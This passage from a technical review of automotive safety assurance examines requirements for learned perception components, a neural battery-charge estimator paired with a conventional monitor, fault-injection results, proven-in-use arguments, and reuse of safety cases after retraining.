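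This corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973. They choose 0.889 instead, after considering safeguards elsewhere in the system and offline validation results, but they neither list the safeguards nor calculate their effect. An accuracy of 0.889 allows about four times as many errors as 0.973. Their recall and precision limits still use the stricter error rate of 0.027.

The result also depends heavily on how errors persist. The formula gives a probability of failure above 1 after about 75 frames, which is impossible. Capping it at 1 would raise the permitted error rate from 2.7% to about 24%, and treating the frames as independent would raise it to 86%. The study's limit of 0.798 on the probability of a frame without a detection matches the calculation for independent frames, since $0.798^{94} \approx 6 \times 10^{-10}$. The two limits therefore seem to be based on opposite assumptions about the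 same camera.

The derivation contains two unit errors. The failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to one run of 143 frames, but the vehicle's limit is per hour. Since 94 frames correspond to 0.94 seconds, the camera apparently takes 100 frames a second, so an hour contains about 2,500 such runs. At 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per run, the total would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 150 times the vehicle's limit. The second error is in the position requirement, which compares a mean squared error, in square metres, with a limit of 0.66 m. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 m, which exceeds that limit.

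Engineers could find all of this because the study records its reasoning, and they could correct it. The paper is short and leaves the full derivations, the treatment of confidence and the data requirements to later work. It reports no trained model that meets the requirements. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that a probability cannot account for a systematic failure, such as a marking the network never detects. They want developers to remove such failures and to repeat the safety process whenever validation reveals one that can be reproduced.

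For robustness, developers divide the ODD into smaller sets of conditions. They begin with one set, such as sunny weather, add rain and other variations one at a time, and stop when the sets cover everything that affects the network. They record the conditions they leave out, such as air temperature, so reviewers can challenge the choice. This is more orderly than requiring all 1,728 combinations at once, but it still relies on experts to recognise which conditions matter.

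### Which figures could move to another vehicle?

Most of the numbers in these two examples describe a particular vehicle as well as the task:

| Figure | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Permitted missed signs per 1,000 miles | The harm a missed sign causes and any other safeguards |
| Detection within 80 m | Speed, braking and reaction time |
| 95% of frames, and 1% false detections | Frame rate, how errors cluster, and the decision rules |
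| Position within 1.2 m | Road layout and the placing of signs |
| Average precision of 0.90 | The three stop-sign requirements and the mix of test images |
| Position error of 0.66 m | The widths of the car and the lane |
| 143 frames | Frame rate, speed and steering |

The 80 m distance is easy to recalculate for other speeds and road surfaces. A car that reacts in one second and brakes gently at 3 m/s² needs about 43 m to stop from 30 mph, 71 m from 40 mph and 147 m from 60 mph. The requirement therefore suits a car driven only in town but not one that also uses fast country roads. If a slippery surface halves the braking, the car needs about 125 m even from 40 mph.

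Changing the camera can alter a requirement that is stated in frames, because the duration of a frame depends on the frame rate. At 100 frames a second, 143 frames last 1.4 seconds, and the lane-centring car travels 44 m with a wrong estimate of its position. At 30 frames a second, they last 4.8 seconds and the car travels 148 m. The 0.94-second limit on extrapolation would still apply with the new camera because it is stated as a time, though a faster car would need a shorter limit.

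The lane-centring limit also depends on the vehicle's width. The 1.8 m wide car has 0.95 m of space on each side of its lane, so a 0.66 m error leaves it inside the markings. A lorry 2.5 m wide has only 0.6 m, so the same error would take it over the line. The stop-sign developers could use a lorry's learned weights as a starting point for a car, but a lane-centring limit set for a car can't be reused for a lorry.

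The decision logic is the easiest dependency to overlook because it lies outside the network. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If engineers changed the tracker to drop the vehicle after four misses, the same detector would be more dangerous at the same error rate.

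The limit on missed signs per 1,000 miles is the best one to reuse, since it is not defined in terms of cameras, frames or braking. However, the miss rate it allows must be recalculated for each route. If a car may miss one stop sign in 1,000 miles and encounters 100 over that distance, the network and its filters may miss 1% of signs. In a city where the car encounters 1,000, they may miss only 0.1%.

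## Battery charge estimation: keeping old failure modes and adding new ones

The stop-sign and lane-centring limits depend on the vehicle in which the network is installed. A manufacturer can also keep the same vehicle and replace one conventional component with a learned one. Martin Skoglund and colleagues at RISE Research Institutes of Sweden examine such a replacement in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*. Their component estimates an electric car's battery charge as a percentage of capacity. The car uses the estimate to predict its range and to avoid overcharging the battery or draining it too far.

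A conventional estimator combines several methods. Coulomb counting starts from a known level and adds up the current that flows in and out:

$$\text{charge}(t) = \text{charge}(0) + \frac{1}{Q}\int_0^t I\,dt,$$

where *I* is the current into the battery and *Q* is its capacity. Small errors build up. In a 200 Ah battery, a sensor that reads 0.5 A too low puts the estimate 10 percentage points too low after 40 hours. The estimator therefore also uses the battery's voltage at rest, which corresponds to a particular charge level, and a physical model of the cell's chemistry. These relationships are not linear, and they vary with temperature, age and how fast the battery discharges.

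The learned estimator is a neural network that converts the last 300 readings of voltage, current and temperature into a charge percentage. It makes each estimate afresh, so a small error in the current reading can't build up as it does in coulomb counting. But engineers can no longer use an equation to calculate how large the resulting error in the estimate will be.

### Why a low estimate is dangerous

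If the estimate is 10 percentage points too low, the battery is full when the car shows 90%, and a charger that relies on the estimate keeps charging. Overcharging heats the cells and breaks down their electrolyte. In extreme cases it leads to thermal runaway, in which the cells go on heating themselves.

*Safety Management of Automotive Rechargeable Energy Storage Systems* (2018), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, traces the malfunctions of a generic battery system to their effects on the vehicle. One analysis lists cell overheating as a hazard if the charge estimate is too low, stuck, intermittent or missing, but lists no hazard if the estimate is too high. The most serious charging scenario is a car left unattended in a home garage while people are in the house. NHTSA rates overheating in that scenario as ASIL B if fire alarms warn the residents and ASIL C if they don't, on a scale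 from A to D.

This analysis covers the effects of a wrong estimate, whatever produced it, so a team can carry most of it over to a learned estimator, but still has to check the details. According to another analysis in the same document, draining a battery too far and then recharging it can also cause a thermal event, and an estimate that is too high could let a car do that. A team that copied only the analysis listing "no hazard" for high estimates would have no requirement against them.

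The severity ratings also depend on the car. NHTSA gives gas escaping from the cells the lowest severity rating, S0, because nobody is at risk in the scenarios it considers, but the RISE team regards gas in the passenger compartment as the most severe hazard.

### Four failure modes from an older list

The estimator acts as a sensor for the rest of the car, so the RISE team start from the failure modes that ISO 26262 lists for sensors and keep the safeguards that the standard pairs with them. They then handle some of the work under three "AI-concerns" of their own.

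| Failure mode | Example in a charge estimate | Conventional safeguards | AI-specific concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of range | 130% | Plausibility check | Validating input ranges |
| Offset | Always 10 points low | Comparing redundant inputs, comparing related sensors, plausibility check | Running test patterns |
| Stuck within the valid range | 60% throughout a charge | Comparing redundant inputs | Monitoring in operation, running test patterns |
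| Oscillation | Swings between 40% and 70% | Comparing related sensors | Monitoring in operation |

The test methods carry over too. Engineers inject faults, measure performance, and use "error guessing", in which testers draw on experience to choose likely faults. For plausibility checks, the team recommend basing those guesses on field experience. Testers have no field experience with a new learned estimator, so they would begin with faults they know from the conventional one.

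The old list of failure modes transfers well because it describes how a signal can be wrong, regardless of the cause. For the same reason, it does little to help testers find the errors. A network might underestimate the charge by 10 percentage points only on cold mornings with an ageing battery. The list covers this error as an offset, but a tester who looks for offsets at room temperature with a new battery will miss it.

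The RISE team therefore add two considerations about data. First, the training data must be relevant, representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Second, because the data describes only the conditions in which it was collected, monitoring in service has to keep checking that the assumptions behind it still hold. The team don't quantify either consideration, for example by specifying how many aged batteries the data must include, and they leave better methods for data quality to future work.

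They compiled the three concerns by going through the old safeguards one at a time and deciding whether each belonged to the network or to a separate monitor. This ties every concern to an established failure mode, but it could miss problems that have no counterpart in the sensor list, so the data considerations have to cover those.

The network falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while the conventional software around it stays under ISO 26262, including software that only prepares the network's inputs. The team leaves out ISO 21448 because the estimator has no complex sensors such as cameras.

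### What a monitor can take over

The RISE design pairs the network with a monitor, a simple conventional component that checks voltage and temperature. The network normally gives the better estimate, but the monitor can block it to prevent thermal runaway. Engineers can then assign the strictest requirements to the monitor, which they can specify and test in the usual way.

Under the approach in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020), engineers must first show that the monitor and the learned component are sufficiently independent, by finding and removing causes that could disable both and failures that could spread from one to the other. They can then treat the learned component as not safety-related and develop the monitor to the integrity level that originally applied to the learned component. For the garage without fire alarms,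 that level would be ASIL C.

A monitor can take over all of the network's safety requirements only if it can intervene in every failure mode of the network. Otherwise, as the RISE team point out, the two share responsibility and the network keeps some of the requirements. A monitor that stops charging at an upper voltage or temperature limit can prevent overcharging however wrong the network's estimate is, but with only upper limits it can't prevent the battery from draining too far. Engineers must either add a lower voltage limit or require the network not to overestimate the charge when the battery is nearly empty.

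The charger must stop whenever the estimate is missing, including when it has been blocked, because NHTSA lists a missing estimate among the malfunctions that lead to overheating.

It may also be difficult to make the network and the monitor independent, because in the general design both receive the same input signals. If they share a voltage sensor that reads too low, the network may underestimate the charge without triggering the monitor. A separate voltage sensor for the monitor would help.

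Morikawa and Matsubara also propose using three or more networks with different inputs, or with different models, training data and development teams. They think simultaneous wrong outputs could then count as a "safe fault", for which ISO 26262 requires no further measures. However, each network might still need protection against systematic failures at the original level, so the monitor is a more direct way to remove requirements from the network.

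### An experiment with stuck bits

The RISE team tested how the network reacts to faulty inputs, using a model that other researchers had trained on data from six mixed discharge cycles of one type of lithium-ion cell. The team chose a version that performs well at 25 °C.

The software scales each input to a number between 0 and 1 and stores it in 64 bits. One bit gives the sign, 11 set the scale (the exponent), and 52 hold the digits. In each run, the team forced one bit of one input to stay at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle. They left out the first two bits because forcing them could have caused errors in the program itself. Testing both stuck values on each of the other 62 bits in all three inputs gave 372 faults. The team then compared the network's estimates under these faults with its estimates from clean data.

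Faults in most digit bits made little difference, while faults in some exponent bits caused large deviations. Voltage faults affected the estimates most, followed by current and then temperature. Forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature readings most but affected the estimates least when applied to temperature, so the ranking could not have been predicted from the input data. The team suggests that the network weights its inputs in a way that is hard to see from outside.

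The effect of a fault also depended on how full the battery was. For bits stuck at 1, voltage faults had the worst effect below about 44% charge, current faults above about 73%, and temperature faults below about 33%. A short test at one charge level could miss the worst effects of two of the three fault types.

Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. If the last exponent bit sticks at 1, a reading between 0.5 and 1 doubles. If the bit before it sticks at 1, a reading between 0.25 and 0.5 quadruples. Both results lie between 1 and 2, outside the valid input range, so a range check would catch them. A bit stuck at 0 makes the reading smaller, sometimes almost zero, but still within range, so engineers would need to compare it with other sensors or check whether it is plausible. The old safeguards are therefore useful, provided engineers apply them to the network's inputs as well as its output.

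The experiment shows that the network is sensitive to such faults, but it can't show that the design is safe:

- The team measured the size of each deviation and not its direction, so the results don't reveal how often a fault made the estimate too low.
- They compared the network with its own clean estimates, not with the battery's true charge.
- The data covers discharging, while the main hazard arises during charging. The team expect the results to illustrate both, and note that an estimate could already be too low when charging begins.
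- A sensor that freezes repeats one plausible reading, whereas a stuck bit usually rescales readings that continue to change. The experiment did not test a frozen sensor.

The team also set no limit on the acceptable error and left testing the monitor to future work. A voltage fault is the most important to test, because voltage affects the network most and is one of the two signals the monitor needs.

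### Could the old estimator's record count?

A manufacturer's conventional estimator may have years of trouble-free service. ISO 26262 lets manufacturers use such a record in a "proven in use" argument, which has its own clause in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018). According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the standard allows manufacturers to bypass its development process only in exceptional cases, and this argument is a common way to do so. The component may come from another vehicle model or another safety-related industry, or be an off-the-shelf product. The manufacturer must show that the component's incident rate is below a limit for the relevant ASIL.

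*The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, explains how to convert such a limit into hours. It uses the bound for failure-free records, but at 70% confidence, whereas IEC 61508 uses 95% or 99%.

| Level | Permitted incident rate | Failure-free hours at 70% confidence | The same at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL D | 1 per billion hours | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
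| ASIL C | 1 per 100 million hours | 120 million | 300 million |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* also gives limits of 100 incidents per billion hours for ASIL B and 1,000 for ASIL A. Because it is a secondary source, engineers should check both figures against the standard before relying on them.

At 70% confidence, a component whose true incident rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of completing the required hours without an incident. A single incident roughly doubles the hours needed, to about 244 million for ASIL C.

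These totals are large, but a popular car model could reach them. About 165,000 cars driven two hours a day would collect 120 million hours in a year. But driving hours are the wrong hours for assessing this hazard, because a low estimate is most dangerous when the battery is charging and almost full.

An estimator with a clean record may also have made errors that nobody recorded. Analog Devices warns that redundancy elsewhere in a system can conceal failures, and that owners often don't report minor ones. If a voltage monitor always ended charging in time, the estimator could have been wrong thousands of times without an incident. When a battery does overheat, someone has to find the cause before counting the incident. According to ISO (2023), a large proportion of battery safety incidents come from faults in electronic systems, in other parts such as the cells, or in both.

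This kind of record describes the estimator and monitor together. It may provide more information about the monitor, which the new car can keep, than about the estimator being replaced.

### Replacing and retraining the model

The old record can't prove that the new estimator works, because a neural network uses a different estimation method from coulomb counting, and the same sensor error affects the two differently. The record can still show how often drivers charge to 100%, what temperatures batteries reach and how sensors fail. Engineers need this information to choose training data and tests.

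A learned estimator could build up its own record of operating hours, but Daniels and Tudor's rule that a change normally restarts the count would also apply to retraining. If the manufacturer released a new version every three months, it would need about 660,000 cars, each driven two hours a day, to collect the 120 million hours required for ASIL C.

Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) compare aviation standards on service history in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*. Under these standards, a change to the software or hardware may invalidate the earlier service history, and the applicant has to analyse whether it does. In the report's own procedure, the applicant also checks whether the new installation allows a wider range of inputs or exchanges data at a different rate. A battery with a different voltage range would need this check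 even if the software stayed the same. Mutuel and colleagues found that most paths through their detailed procedure end with discarding the service history.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) go further for learned components in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. They consider developers who validate a general-purpose model in advance and then fine-tune it, that is, train it further for a specific task. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour, they conclude that it makes all the earlier proofs and validations obsolete.

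This is hard to dispute for claims about the model's outputs. A test result applies to the weights that engineers tested, and a small change in those weights may greatly change the outputs for some inputs. Morikawa and Matsubara add that engineers can't analyse the impact of retraining in fine detail, so they have to revalidate the whole learned system each time.

But a safety case contains more than claims about outputs. Although retraining the battery network makes the earlier test results obsolete, much of the work that produced them can be reused. Overcharging still has the same effect on a cell, and the test bench and recorded charging cycles still work.

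### Keeping part of an old safety case

*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (ISO, 2012) explains that, under the first edition of ISO 26262, manufacturers who altered a system released before the standard had to apply the standard only to their modifications. This is a precedent for limiting the work to what has changed, but it does not establish whether the old evidence still supports the altered system.

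Change-impact analysis addresses this question. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, developed a formal version for families of related products. After a change, their method labels each part of the old safety case "reuse" if the claim still holds, "revise" if it no longer holds, and "recheck" if the analysis can't determine which.

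The analysis first works down from the top claim, updating every claim that refers to a changed design and checking whether each step of the argument is still valid. If it can't determine this, it marks everything below that step for rechecking, because a person has to review the step before anyone spends time on the evidence beneath it. It then works back up from the evidence to find which claims still have support.

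Murphy and colleagues demonstrate the method on medical devices and not on learned components. Applied to the battery, the labels might look like this:

| Claim in the safety case | A network replaces the conventional estimator | Engineers retrain the network |
|---|---|---|
| A low estimate can cause overcharging | Reuse | Reuse |
| The monitor stops charging in unsafe conditions | Reuse, if the cells, sensors and limits are the same | Reuse, on the same conditions |
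| The estimate is accurate enough | Recheck | Recheck |
| Faulty inputs cause only tolerable errors | Recheck | Recheck |
| This version has a sufficient service record | Revise | Revise |

This supports a narrower version of Ullrich and colleagues' argument. Every claim about the network's behaviour needs new evidence after retraining, but claims about the hazard and the monitor can still hold. Moving more safety requirements to the monitor preserves more of the safety case. The analysis saves little inside the network, because engineers can't trace a changed weight to the particular estimates it affects.

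The method can save more work across a range of car models. A manufacturer might sell cars with two types of cell, with either estimator, and with or without fast charging. These three choices make eight products, and each further yes-or-no option doubles the number. Murphy and colleagues write one safety case for the whole family and attach to each claim a condition stating which products it covers. The claim about the network's accuracy would apply only to cars that have the network, while the overcharging hazard would apply to every car in the range.

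The analysis can follow only dependencies that somebody has written down. Suppose the manufacturer starts buying cells from another supplier and leaves the network unchanged. If the accuracy claim refers only to the software, the analysis will label the claim "reuse", although the training data came from the old cells. Ariane 5's documents had a similar gap concerning the rocket's trajectory. The battery's safety case would need to name the cell type, temperature range and age of the batteries on which the accuracy claim is based, so that a change in any of them triggers a new check.
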